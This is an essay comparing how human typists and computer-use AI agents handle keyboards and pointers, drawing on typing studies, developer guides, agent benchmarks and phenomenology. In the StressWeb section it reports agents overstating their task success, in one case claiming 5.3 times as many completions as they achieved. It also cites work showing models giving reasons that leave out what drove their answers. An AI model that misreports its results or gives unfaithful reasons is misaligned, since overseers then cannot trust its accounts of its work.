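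But the two groups typed equally automatically by the usual tests. Seeing a word primed both groups to type its letters, both were poor at recalling the keyboard layout, and naming a hand affected both to a similar degree. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that the second group's typing is as automatic as a touch typist's and is slower because of how they use their fingers. I trust the hand test less than the others, because people who use their fingers inconsistently may not always type a given letter with the same hand.

 

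Feit, Weir and Oulasvirta measured where typists look in *How We Type* (2016). Thirty people wore eye-tracking glasses and 26 small markers on each hand. Eight cameras tracked the markers at 240 frames a second. The participants read a sentence, memorised it and typed it.

| Average | Touch typists (13) | Other typists (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Words a minute | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Share of time looking at the keyboard | 20% | 41% |
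| Looks down per sentence | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| Fingers used | 8.5 | 6.2 |

The trained and untrained typists were equally fast, unlike those at Vanderbilt, perhaps because Feit and colleagues chose participants to cover a wide range of speeds. The untrained typists spent twice as long looking at the keyboard, though they looked down only a little more often. Typists in both groups varied a great deal. The best predictors of speed were whether a person always used the same finger for a key, whether that finger was already moving toward the key during the previous stroke, and how still the hands stayed.

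In both groups, looking down more was associated with slower typing, but the drop in speed was steeper among touch typists. Some of the others typed fast despite glancing down often. A touch typist who looks at the keys has probably lost their place or needs a rare symbol. For people who type another way, looking may be a regular part of the skill, as it is in threading a needle.

Eye tracking can miss attention to the fingers, because people can attend to their fingers without looking at them. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, Rieger and Bart (2016) asked 132 ten-finger typists and 161 others how much they attended to the screen, the keys, their fingers and the feeling of moving them. The ten-finger typists reported attending less to the keys and their fingers than the others did. In both groups, people who rated themselves as better typists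 also reported attending less to the keys.

The two groups reported paying equally little attention to the feeling of their movements while typing. But the ten-finger typists said they relied on it more to detect errors, and more often reported simply knowing that something was about to go wrong. Rieger and Bart think that typists process touch mostly without being aware of it, and become aware of it when a stroke feels wrong. Heidegger described the same pattern for broken tools, though here the fault is in the finger and not the tool. Typists' own ratings are weak evidence for Rieger and Bart's view, since people may repeat what they were taught in typing lessons, and can't report how much they use touch if they never notice it.

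The ten-finger typists also reported paying slightly more attention to the keyboard when composing than when copying. Composing leaves the eyes free because there is no source text to read, so a typist may glance at the keys without needing to see them. Someone searching for a word may rest their eyes on the keyboard without noticing anything there, and the keyboard is then as transparent as it would be if they were looking elsewhere.

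For this reason, no single measure can rank typists by how transparent their keyboards are. The Vanderbilt typists who used their own fingering depended on seeing the keys, yet they seemed to think about individual keystrokes no more than touch typists did. Their keyboards were less transparent if measured by where they looked, but equally transparent if measured by what they had to think about. Transparency also changes with the task, even for the same typist. A touch typist can write a letter without thinking about the keys, then slow down to pick out each one for a password full of symbols.

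## How computer-use agents press keys and move the pointer

A computer-use agent is built around an AI model that takes in text and pictures and produces text. To type or click, the model writes a short command, and ordinary software turns that command into input for the computer. With some commands, the model decides on every key press explicitly, like a beginner looking for each letter in turn, but it does not do this when entering text in the usual way.

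### From a screenshot to a key press

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual cycle. The developer's program sends the model a task and a list of available commands. The model may ask for a screenshot, and the program returns one. The model may then write reasoning before it gives a command, such as a left click at position 512, 742. The program carries out the click on a computer that the developer controls, then reports back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a command.

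The model never operates the desktop itself. OpenAI warns developers that the label "completed" on a call means only that its model has finished writing the call. Their own program still has to execute it.

Anthropic's list has 17 commands. Most concern the pointer or the screen, and three concern the keyboard. The `key` command presses a key or a combination, such as Control and S, up to 100 times. The `hold_key` command keeps a key down for a set number of seconds. The `type` command enters a string of text wherever the keyboard focus is. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, lists much the same commands, plus separate ones for pressing and releasing a key.

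People steer a mouse pointer by watching it move and correcting it on the way, usually without thinking of its position as a pair of numbers. A model has to write the position as numbers. Anthropic counts pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, while Google uses a grid from 0 to 1000, on which a horizontal position of 450 means pixel 648 on a screen 1,440 pixels wide. But the model doesn't have to specify the path. *SCUBA* (2025), a test of agents on Salesforce's business software, uses a command list from an earlier benchmark, OSWorld, that lets the model set where the pointer should end up and how many seconds the movement should take, and software fills in the path.

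The software that carries out a model's typing command sometimes adds key presses that the model did not issue. In Google's sample code, it first presses the Mac shortcut for "select all", then Backspace, and only then enters the text. An agent asked to add one sentence to a half-finished letter could therefore delete the letter.

### Sixty characters and a save

Suppose someone wants to add this sentence to a letter and save the file: "I am sorry about Sunday, and I regret what I said at dinner." It has 13 words and 60 characters, counting spaces and punctuation.

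A person typing at 68 words a minute, the average for Logan and Crump's students, takes about 10.6 seconds to type 60 characters. In the two-loop theory, the outer loop supplies 13 words and the inner loop turns them into 64 key presses, including four of the Shift key. To save, the typist forms one more intention and presses two more keys.

An agent can do the same with two commands, one to type the string and one to press Control and S. The model builds the string out of tokens, which are pieces of text, often a common word or a punctuation mark. No token stands for a key press, and the software works out the keys from the finished string. According to Orgo's *Type text*, the instructions for one commercial service, the software sends each character as a separate keystroke, by default 12 milliseconds after the last. At that rate, 60 characters take about 0.7 seconds.

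| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the outer loop or the model | 13 words and the intention to save | 2 commands, with about 15 tokens of text to type |
| Key presses for the sentence | 64, selected by the inner loop | 60, sent by software |
| Key presses for the save | Control and S | Control and S, both named by the model |
| Time taken by the sentence's key presses | 10.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
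| Checks during typing | Touch at every key, and sight of the screen | None until the next screenshot |

The agent may not finish any sooner than the person. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *cua-speedrun* that it typically takes 2 to 3 seconds from issuing an action to receiving the next screenshot. The model also needs time to produce its output. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a low reasoning setting, took 89.5 seconds and 5.9 rounds of output per task, or about 15 seconds a round. Typing an apology is easier than those tasks and would probably go faster. Either way, key presses take up nearly all of the person's time and hardly any of the agent's.

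The model determines the spelling, so if it writes "sory", the software types "sory". But it determines the spelling as part of writing the sentence, just as it would in a chat reply that never passes through a keyboard.

If the model had to issue each character as its own `key` command and wait 2 to 3 seconds for a screenshot each time, the waiting alone would take two to three minutes. Agents occasionally work this way when they pick the wrong command. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on its low reasoning setting, repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. It averaged 56 steps and 492 seconds a task and scored 33.6 per cent. On the medium setting, it averaged 32.5 steps and 268 seconds and scored 57.6 per cent.

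### Several actions in one output

The model doesn't have to wait for a new screenshot after each command. It can send a short sequence of commands, which Anthropic calls a batch, and the developer's program runs them in order. In Anthropic's example, the model clicks on a search box, types "pictures of cats" and requests a screenshot, all in one response. OpenAI's example combines a click with typing the word "penguin".

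*CUA-Gym* (2026) describes agents that began to batch their actions during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The rules allowed several actions in one output but did not require them. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra, on its "xhigh" reasoning setting, to one action per response, its score stayed at 91.6 per cent but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127.

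When a model sends actions in a batch, it gets no screenshot between them. Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch at the first command that fails, but a click that lands beside its target doesn't count as a failure, because the software clicked where the model told it to and can return "OK". If the next command types text, the text goes into whatever has the keyboard focus. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends batches for filling in several fields or chaining keyboard shortcuts, and advises against them when an agent is exploring an unfamiliar program or recovering from an error.

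A typist who drifts off the home row feels it at the next key, or at least sees the wrong letter appear, but an agent in the middle of a batch of actions gets no such feedback.

### Scripts that go around the keyboard

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends a different method, in which the model writes a short program and the developer's software runs it on the computer. The program can contain loops and conditions, so the model might write one instruction to repeat for every row instead of specifying 200 separate clicks. The session stays open between calls, so a later program can use what an earlier one set up.

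Whether such a program uses the keyboard depends on the library it calls. PyAutoGUI, a Python library, moves the pointer and sends key presses much as the ordinary commands do. Playwright controls a web browser and can act on the parts of a page directly. In one of OpenAI's examples, which uses Playwright, the model fills in a form for a visitor's badge by giving commands rather than writing a program. It asks to type "Mira" into the box labelled "Name" and gives no coordinates. The software puts the text into the box without moving the pointer or simulating any key presses.

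The model could add the apology in a similar way. Anthropic offers a command for editing text files, which Claude models typically use alongside the screen commands. If the letter is a plain text file, the model can insert the sentence with a single edit. The edit changes the file on disk, so the model doesn't need to save it separately.

### Key signals twenty times a second

Some models work at a finer grain than a typist's keystrokes. In OpenAI's Video PreTraining project of 2022, contractors played Minecraft while software recorded their keys and mouse. The researchers trained a model on these recordings to infer which keys a player was pressing in a video. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online footage, then trained a second model on the labeled footage to play the game. The second model takes in the picture and outputs the state of the keys and the mouse 20 times a second.

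A typist at 68 words a minute makes a stroke every 176 milliseconds, so a model working at this rate would produce three or four outputs per stroke. The whole apology would take about 212 outputs, each specifying only which keys are down at that instant. This is in a plain sense the most explicit keyboard control available, but it involves the least deliberation, because the model writes no reasoning between outputs. The project trained the model to play a game, so it shows that a model can learn such control from recordings of people, but not that anyone would want to enter text this way.

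Models can also learn to use ordinary commands from videos of people working at computers. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trains models on the actions recorded in such videos, with a written thought attached to each step.

### Hitting the target

The best agents now outscore people on whole tasks. OSWorld, which sets tasks in ordinary programs on a Linux desktop and checks the results automatically, has a human reference score of 72.4 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues list four recent models with reported scores of between 78.7 and 86.1 per cent on a revised version. In their own tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8 per cent over five runs on the low setting. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the human score, because they gave partial credit and used 50 tasks selected to preserve the ranking of the models on the full set, but the margin is large.

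Longer tasks are harder. On OSWorld 2.0, which is made up of such tasks, the best agent in the same tests scored 76.9 per cent and took about 21 minutes per task.

These scores are a poor measure of single-click accuracy, since an agent can miss a button, notice and try again. Anthropic's guidance from May 2026, which covers Claude models older than those above, says that clicks on ordinary buttons and input fields are reliable at suitable screen resolutions. Accuracy falls as targets get smaller. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very sharp screen shrinks to about 5 pixels when the software reduces the screenshot to the recommended size. Anthropic suggests letting the model zoom in, or using keyboard shortcuts for the smallest targets.

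Some misses come from the software between the model and the screen. Suppose the program shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,280 by 720, and the model correctly gives the position of a button in the exact centre as 640, 360. If the program doesn't scale those coordinates back up, the click lands a third of the way across the real screen and a third of the way down. Every click will be off towards the top left, however well the model locates its targets.

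Aggarwal and colleagues also found faults in several widely used tools, using a test application they built that records the key presses and clicks it receives and compares them with the intended ones. Unlike a typist, who can feel a key stick, a model gets only a report and a screenshot, so it may have no way to tell a faulty tool from its own mistake.

The timing of the screenshot matters too. The same researchers built faster software that returned a screenshot within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action. This cut the time spent carrying out actions and returning screenshots from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, yet GPT-6 Astra took longer overall, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. Some screenshots were taken before the program had responded. In one case the model opened the "Save As" window and received a screenshot without the window in it. It asked for another, which arrived 5.8 seconds later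 and showed the window open. Waiting a tenth of a second would have been enough. The researchers attribute the problem to the models never having trained on computers that respond so fast. If so, faster equipment disrupted a routine that suited the old equipment, as it might for a person.

Anthropic says that reasoning helps computer use most when the model has to plan a sequence or deal with an unexpected window. It describes most computer-use actions as "perceptual and mechanical", and found that its older models gained no accuracy from the highest reasoning setting. The tests by Aggarwal and colleagues fit this fairly well. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6 per cent on OSWorld at both the low and medium settings, but took about twice as long at medium. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it scored 35.3 per cent at low and 59.9 per cent at medium.

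### Getting back on course

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can recover after something goes wrong. The researchers kept only successful runs that completed the task again every time the same actions were replayed. They returned to a point partway through a run and had a model disrupt the computer's state. The agent then had up to ten steps to undo the disruption. It passed if the screen matched the earlier point and replaying the remaining original actions still completed the task.

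Without special instructions, agents rarely managed to restore an earlier state. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest models in the test, did poorly, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers showed the agents the earlier state and told them to restore it, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average, with general-purpose models gaining the most. The researchers suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back.

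The test gives credit only for returning to the earlier state, which isn't always the best way to deal with a mistake. A person who has opened the wrong menu may reach the right command from there. An agent that reached its goal by another route would have failed.

It also isn't clear how much the ability to go back helps at present. With a recovery step added, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent over two runs, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9 to 51.6 per cent, perhaps because failed recovery attempts led it further astray. The newer models at the top of the September tests may do better, but Bang and colleagues didn't test them.

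### What agents write about the interface

Bang and colleagues also read what agents wrote before acting in cases where the computer had returned to a nearly correct state. In one case, the task was to align the text on several slides. The pointer happened to be on an alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. In another, the agent was changing a document's font. A terminal window now covered the screen, but the agent scrolled to look for Times New Roman and wrote as though the font list were still open.

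These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such faults occur, but they suggest two different kinds. In the first case, the agent gave too much weight to a stray detail of the interface. In the second, its text described an interface that was no longer on the screen, a mistake like that of a typist who goes on writing after the keyboard has come unplugged.

The examples show what agents did and wrote, but they are weaker evidence of why, because the text may not reflect what drove the action. In an experiment unrelated to computer use, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged sample questions so that the correct option was always first. Language models then leaned towards the first option and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Bang and colleagues didn't run a comparable check on their agents' text.

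The way some developers prepare training data is a further reason for caution. The instructions in *VideoAgentTrek* call for a first-person thought to go with each recorded action, written without hedging and based mainly on pictures of the screen before and after the action. Any speech in the video is to be treated as a weak hint. If a red circle marks where the person clicked, the thought must not mention it. The person in the video may have had quite different reasons, or none they could have reported. A model trained on such material learns to produce plausible reasons for clicks from examples that were made up afterward.

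Developers don't always get to read a model's full reasoning. The Claude models that support Anthropic's newest set of commands leave it out of the reply by default, though developers can request a summary. Google's newer models attach an "intent" to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination," which Google says explains the model's reasoning. In Google's example, though, the intent comes after the coordinates. If the model generates them in that order, it chose where to click before it wrote the reason.

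## Whether a keyboard could become transparent to an artificial agent

A computer-use agent writes out a command for each click and each stretch of typing, which seems to leave no room for a tool that its user has stopped noticing. A sceptic could put this as an argument:

1. A transparent effector, such as a practised typist's key, is not itself an object of decision for its user.
2. A computer-use agent decides explicitly on each effector command.
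3. So the effectors of a computer-use agent are never transparent to it.

The argument works only if "decide" means the same thing throughout. If it means selecting a key from among the others, human typists fail the test too, since their inner loop selects every key. If it means using thought that the user could have given to the letter being written, then plausibly nobody decides on a transparent key. But the sceptic then has to show that agents think about their clicks in this way, and writing the clicks down doesn't show that they do.

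The claim about transparent tools needs a small qualification, because a user can choose a tool deliberately and still stop noticing it in use. A carpenter may stop to choose between a hammer and a mallet, then lose awareness of the hammer once the nailing starts. Some of an agent's explicit decisions are similar. If an agent chooses a keyboard shortcut over a menu, for example, we learn little about how it then handles the keyboard.

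### What an explicit command shows

A language model acts only by producing output, and it produces the command "click(512, 742)" the same way it produces "I am sorry about Sunday", one token after another. If a command were an object of decision just because it is explicit, so would be every comma in a chat reply. People who dictate a letter also say each word aloud, but this doesn't show that they deliberated over each one.

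The reasoning that many agents write before they act seems to be better evidence for the sceptic, though some of it exists only because the agents were told to write it. Bang and colleagues print the instructions for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, one of the agents in their experiments, which tell it to write a small plan and then sum up its next action, with the target, in one sentence. An agent that follows these instructions will write a plan even for clicking "OK". A typist who had to announce every key would leave a similar record, however well they knew the keyboard.

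Taking away the written reasoning is a more informative test. OpenAI's Minecraft player set the state of its keys 20 times a second without writing anything in between, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored as well on OSWorld at a low reasoning setting as at a medium one. So agents can do a good deal of routine clicking with little or no written deliberation. Neither result rules out some weighing of alternatives inside the network before each token.

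The argument may appeal partly because the commands are explicit to *us*. Anyone who reads an agent's log can see every click. That gives the reader some of what Andrada, Clowes and Smart call reflective transparency in *Varieties of Transparency*, but the reader still can't tell from the log whether the agent attends to the mouse.

The sceptic could still object that a model seems to have no separate process to take over the clicking. A typist's outer loop leaves the keys to another process, which is hardly disturbed within a familiar word when the typist is also remembering digits. A model produces the coordinates of a button and the wording of an apology with the same network. But Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network had no separate levels either. One network may be able to do two things without either interfering with the other, and this could be measured.

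### Keys that were never there

When an agent enters text in the usual way, software selects the keys, so if keys are the agent's effectors, the agent does not decide on each one. It would be odd to conclude that the keys are transparent to it. An executive who dictates to a secretary pays no attention to the secretary's keyboard because the executive isn't using it. The keyboard hasn't withdrawn from the executive's attention, since the executive never had to learn it.

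If the E key fails, a typist's attention returns to a key they have pressed for years, whereas an agent investigating the same fault from a screenshot would be dealing with the key for the first time. Functional transparency therefore requires users to operate a thing themselves, as well as to devote no control to it.

An artificial agent could in principle practise on a keyboard if it had to enter all its text by pressing and releasing individual keys. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) lists separate commands for these two actions in an open model called EvoCUA. It's hard to see, though, why anyone would want a model to enter all its text this way.

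In present agents, the commands, the pointer and its coordinates are more promising candidates for becoming transparent, because a model does practise with these during training. The agents in *CUA-Gym* began to send several actions in one output when the rules allowed but did not require it, which resembles the way typists come to handle a word as one unit. This isn't enough to show incorporation, because Merleau-Ponty's typist takes the keyboard into a body that already has a practical grasp of where things are, and nobody has identified what would play that part in a model. But it does show that practice can change how a model groups its actions, and a theory of artificial incorporation would have to start from something like this.

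### Clicking by numbers

Merleau-Ponty says that the typist's intention doesn't set up the keys as objective locations, but an agent that writes "click(512, 742)" seems to set up its target as one.

One reply is that the numbers in a click may be only the form in which this effector takes its instructions, as muscles take theirs in nerve impulses. Those impulses must somehow fix how far the finger travels, though the typist doesn't think of a distance. This is a fair point, but the model's knowledge of a position is already in a form it can report. It can usually answer "Where is the Save button?" with the same kind of numbers it would put in a click, whereas a typist who hits the P without fail often can't say where it is.

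Researchers could test how far this goes by adapting the blank-keyboard experiments. They would ask an agent for the positions of 50 buttons and, in separate runs, have it click on them. If the clicks were clearly more accurate than the stated positions, the agent would resemble typists, who find keys better than they can report where the keys are. Equal accuracy would suggest that the agent clicks by consulting a location it could state, which is the theory of skill that Merleau-Ponty rejected for people.

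Some agents find a part of the page, such as the box for a name, by its label rather than its coordinates. This is closer to Heidegger's view that people encounter equipment by what it is for. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the interface while an agent works, such agents coped worse with visual changes than agents that use coordinates, though one might expect them to cope better. Visual disturbances reduced the success rates of three agents that click by coordinates by between 6.6 and 12.5 per cent, and those of three that act on page elements by between 20.0 and 62.5 per cent. *RealGUINoise* warns that the method of targeting doesn't explain the difference by itself, and the agents surely differ in other ways.

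Self-Operating Computer, one of the agents that used coordinates, had the highest success rate under disturbance and also changed its actions the most. The researchers think it kept locating its targets afresh. If so, it did well as a careful beginning typist does, by looking for the key every time. Coping with a disturbance is therefore poor evidence that a tool is transparent.

### The typists' tests, applied to agents

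Three of the experiments on people carry over fairly directly to an artificial agent: changing what a control does, falsifying what the screen shows, and adding a second task. All three bear on functional transparency. They could bear on phenomenal transparency only if the agent had experiences, and no result from them would show that it did.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of a changed control. The researchers built ten websites with 149 tasks, then altered the sites in six ways without changing the tasks. In two of the altered versions, some buttons that normally respond to a single click needed a double click. One version displayed a notice about the new rule. In the other, a single click only selected the item, and the agent had to work out that it needed to double-click. Scripts checked whether the agent reached set points in each task. The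 researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and allowed them 100 steps a task. Computer science graduate students did the same tasks and passed every check.

| How the website behaved | Checks the agents passed | Agents' steps per task | People's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 54% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Clicks and text entries failed at random | 46% | 67 | 10.3 |
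| Some buttons needed a double click, with a notice | 31% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Some buttons needed a double click, without a notice | 26% | 91 | 7.7 |

The agents often repeated a single click that did nothing. A notice on the page giving the double-click rule helped only a little, much as knowing that the A has moved doesn't stop an English typist from writing "qnd" on a French keyboard. This is a problem for the sceptic, because a system that decided afresh on each click should have followed the rule. The agents behaved more as if the single click came with the intention to press a button and wasn't a separate decision.

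The agents also overstated their success, in the worst case claiming to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. In Heidegger's account a tool that fails becomes conspicuous, but these agents often finished without any sign in their reports that a tool had failed. They also did not adapt as Merleau-Ponty's organist does in an hour, whereas the students needed less than one extra step per task. The agents' clicking seems to have been automatic in the rigid way that Merleau-Ponty associated with reflexes.

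The numbers probably overstate this, because an agent that can't get past one altered button will fail every later check in the task. The agents were also failing nearly half the checks on the ordinary sites. Newer models are much better at operating computers, and they may also be better at moving on when a click does nothing.

A researcher could test how an agent responds to a false screen by copying Logan and Crump's experiment. When the agent enters "sorry", a program would sometimes alter the screenshot to show "sorru", and at other times it would enter "sorru" in the document and show "sorry". The researcher would then ask the agent what it had typed. Unlike a typist, an agent can normally check its own commands, because they stay in the text it works from. If it still took the blame for "sorru", it would be relying on the screen over an exact record of its actions. The typists' slowing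 after an error has no obvious counterpart in an agent, although the researcher could check whether its reasoning gets longer.

Some benchmarks already expose agents to changes they didn't cause. In their recovery experiments, Bang and colleagues instruct a disrupting model to derail the task with one drastic action instead of a series of small mistakes. *AgentHijack* (2026) includes simulated accidental mouse or keyboard input that triggers buttons. In both set-ups the screen accurately shows what has happened, so neither is a false-screen test. But researchers could easily ask the agent at the end which changes it had made.

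The second-task experiment matters most for the sceptic's argument, because it measures whether using the interface detracts from the work. In one version, a model would write the apology as a plain chat reply and, in separate runs, in a word processor that it has to operate itself. Judges who didn't know which letter came from where would compare the wording. If the letters were equally good, operating the word processor would not have harmed the writing. The researcher should leave out runs in which the text never reached the document, since those show a failure to operate the program rather than an effect on the writing.

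A drop in quality would still need explaining. Andrada and colleagues adopt the philosopher Richard Heersmink's distinction between procedural transparency (ease in operating a device) and representational transparency (ease in reading what it displays). An agent might click without effort and still work hard to interpret the screenshot. Giving it a written description of the screen in some runs would help separate the two.

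The fluctuation analysis from the mouse experiments doesn't transfer as well to an artificial agent, though it might help with a system whose experience is in doubt because it needs no report from the user. Software spaces out an agent's key presses at a fixed interval, and the gaps between its commands depend partly on how busy the company's servers are, so the analysis would mostly reflect the timing of the equipment.

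### An agent's own account of typing

The agent's own account would be close to worthless as evidence, though asking for it would be simpler. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a fair amount of Heidegger and many reports from typists that the keys vanish when the words are flowing. A model may well describe typing in the same terms, even if all its text reaches the document through software that never simulates a key press. A denial would be no better as evidence, since a model may have learned from its developers to say that it experiences nothing.

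In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with the reasons chatbots give. In their imagined clinic, an assistant recommends fast-tracking a patient with chest pain. When a doctor asks what would change the recommendation, the assistant gives the plausible but vague answer that it depends on the overall picture. With a simple points score, the staff could change one test result and see exactly what effect it had. Pafla and colleagues conclude that fluent reasons can mimic understanding, and that people need ways to act on a system and check what it does.

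The same approach works for reports about tools. A researcher could have an agent enter text through simulated key presses in some runs and by direct insertion into the page in others, and ask it each time what the typing was like. If it described the keys receding from attention in both, the description wouldn't depend on how it entered the text. A description that changed with the method would be better evidence, though the agent might be drawing on the list of commands it can see.

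### Whether an agent has a world of use

Some readers of Heidegger would say that all this testing comes too late, because an artificial agent has no world in which anything is *for* anything, and so has no equipment that could withdraw. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, applies this view to present-day neural networks. The main technical example is the attention mechanism, which determines how much a model draws on each token in its input. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and combines them:

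Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here Q, K and V collect the lists for all the tokens, and d is the length of a key (unrelated to the keys on a keyboard). The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Shakeri says that the mechanism therefore treats tokens only as present-at-hand, as objects with measurable properties. Shakeri also thinks that a model that relies on external tools uses them in an entirely present-at-hand way.

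The formula alone does not establish the conclusion. A neuroscientist could describe a typist's visual system as weighted sums of firing rates, and the keyboard would still be ready-to-hand for the typist. Shakeri considers a related objection, that animals' brains may also work by minimising prediction errors, and replies that a zebra does this within a life it can lose. Nothing is at stake for a model beyond the error score its training reduces. So the case rests on what Heidegger calls Care, the way things matter to a being whose time is limited, and the mathematics of attention adds very little.

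It is also unclear what evidence could count against Shakeri's view. Shakeri grants that the engineering works, so an agent that used a keyboard perfectly would be no objection. But then failures can't support the view either. Shakeri nonetheless cites some, such as image generators that draw trousers with three legs, as an "empirical signature" of having no world. Shakeri calls the reading an interpretation and denies that anything a network computes is literally one of the structures Heidegger found in human existence. But Shakeri still claims that AI systems have no world and no Care, and that this helps explain why they can't question their own goals. The reading is a useful reminder of how much Heidegger meant by "equipment", but it doesn't establish that an agent's keyboard is present-at-hand.

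Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a button functions as equipment for an agent if the agent uses it to save a file, finds another way to save when the button is missing, and ignores it once the file is saved. Pafla and colleagues, who draw on both Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, allow that an environment can offer possibilities for action to an AI as well as to a person.

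This is a good answer for functional transparency, but it leaves out the end of Heidegger's chain of references, the for-the-sake-of-which. When an agent writes an apology on somebody's behalf, the friendship at the end of the chain belongs to the person who asked. On the mode-of-being reading, that may be enough to make the keyboard equipment, but it would be equipment in the person's world and would not need to be transparent to the agent.

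Shakeri proposes that the AI itself should be ready-to-hand, an instrument that disappears into its user's work. This suits some systems better than others. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, distinguishes AI that normally operates without a user, such as a self-driving car, from devices that work in a tight loop with one, such as many phone apps. An agent that works alone on a task for twenty minutes is more like the car. Its user may forget about it, but only because they aren't using it in the meantime.

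### Where the agent ends and its tools begin

Transparency plays a different role in the debate over whether a tool can be part of its user's mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could be part of the memory of a man who relied on it as others rely on recall. Clark later distinguished transparent technologies from opaque ones and thought the transparent ones were better candidates for becoming part of us. Wheeler has argued that a tool must be transparent to become part of its user's mind.

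Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, also make it a condition, but for different reasons. They belong to the enactive school, which understands the mind as sense-making, the activity of a living body that keeps itself going and finds things significant in relation to that. They contrast *incorporation* with mere *extension*. To be incorporated, a tool has to become something the living body acts and perceives through, and adding a useful part to a system isn't enough. On this view a computer-use agent couldn't incorporate a keyboard however well it typed, because it has no self-sustaining body.

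Smart and colleagues conclude that transparency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for cognitive extension. One argument against requiring transparency is that people's own faculties aren't always transparent. Someone struggling to remember a name is well aware of trying, yet the memory is still part of their mind, so it would be unfair to demand more of a notebook. Defenders of the requirement have replied that transparency belongs to how a person uses a thing, so the same object can be transparent in one respect and opaque in another at the same moment, as when a writer thinks through a notebook while noticing its torn cover.

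The dispute bears on agents because it is unclear what belongs to an agent. The software that carries out its commands might be a tool, or it might be part of the agent, as muscles are part of a typist. If whatever is transparent counted as part of the user, we would need to know whether the software was transparent to the agent before we could say what the agent is, but we can't ask whether it is transparent to the agent until we know what the agent is. Smart and colleagues' position avoids this circularity because it lets us settle the boundary on other grounds, such as what developers trained together or what stays the same from task to task. Andrada and colleagues add that transparency always depends on a particular user's skill. So even with the boundary settled, the answer could differ between AI agents. One model might handle a mouse fluently while another, using the same software,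 might not.

### Modelling the effects of one's own output

A tool can be phenomenally transparent to an artificial agent only if the agent has experience from which the tool could be absent. To help assess whether a system has experience, Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness in 2023, and they set out the method again in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Each indicator is a feature that makes a system a somewhat better candidate for consciousness, though none of them settles the matter.

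Butlin, Long and colleagues include embodiment among their indicators of consciousness. A system meets this indicator if it models how its outputs change its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control. For example, someone who turns their head expects the whole view to shift, so they don't mistake the shift for a moving room. The system doesn't need a physical body, so one that controls a figure in a simulated world can qualify.

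Their assessment depended partly on how a system was trained. They doubted that a robot whose parts had learned by imitating people met the indicator, because it had not seen the effects of its own outputs during training. They considered DeepMind's AdA a stronger candidate, because it learned by reinforcement in a simulated world and had to predict the results of its past actions. By this standard, a computer-use agent trained by reinforcement on real programs is a better candidate than one trained on videos of people.

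Some evidence suggests that computer-use agents anticipate the effects of their outputs. An agent that clicks on a search box and types in the same batch, with no screenshot in between, acts as though the box will have keyboard focus. But it may only have learned that typing usually follows such clicks, which it could do without a model of why. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a system to anticipate how its actions will change what it senses and to be surprised when the expected change doesn't happen. Bai and colleagues' agents kept clicking buttons that did nothing, so they would do badly by that standard.

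Meeting the embodiment indicator doesn't require transparency. A beginner who looks for the E, presses it and checks that an E has appeared has a model of how the key changes the screen and uses it for control, but the keyboard is far from transparent to them. The beginner would also pass the stricter test, since they would be surprised to see a Q. So if researchers found that an agent predicted the result of every click and corrected itself when a prediction failed, they would know that it met the indicator but not whether it was more like the beginner or the expert.

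A system might also use an effector fluently without meeting the indicator. Butlin, Long and colleagues discuss a simulated rat that learned to control a body with 38 ways of moving. They note that it may have solved its tasks with a stock of fixed movements, such as running and rearing, that needed no continuous correction. If so, moving its legs took up no control that it could have used for anything else, yet it may have had no model of how its movements changed what it saw.
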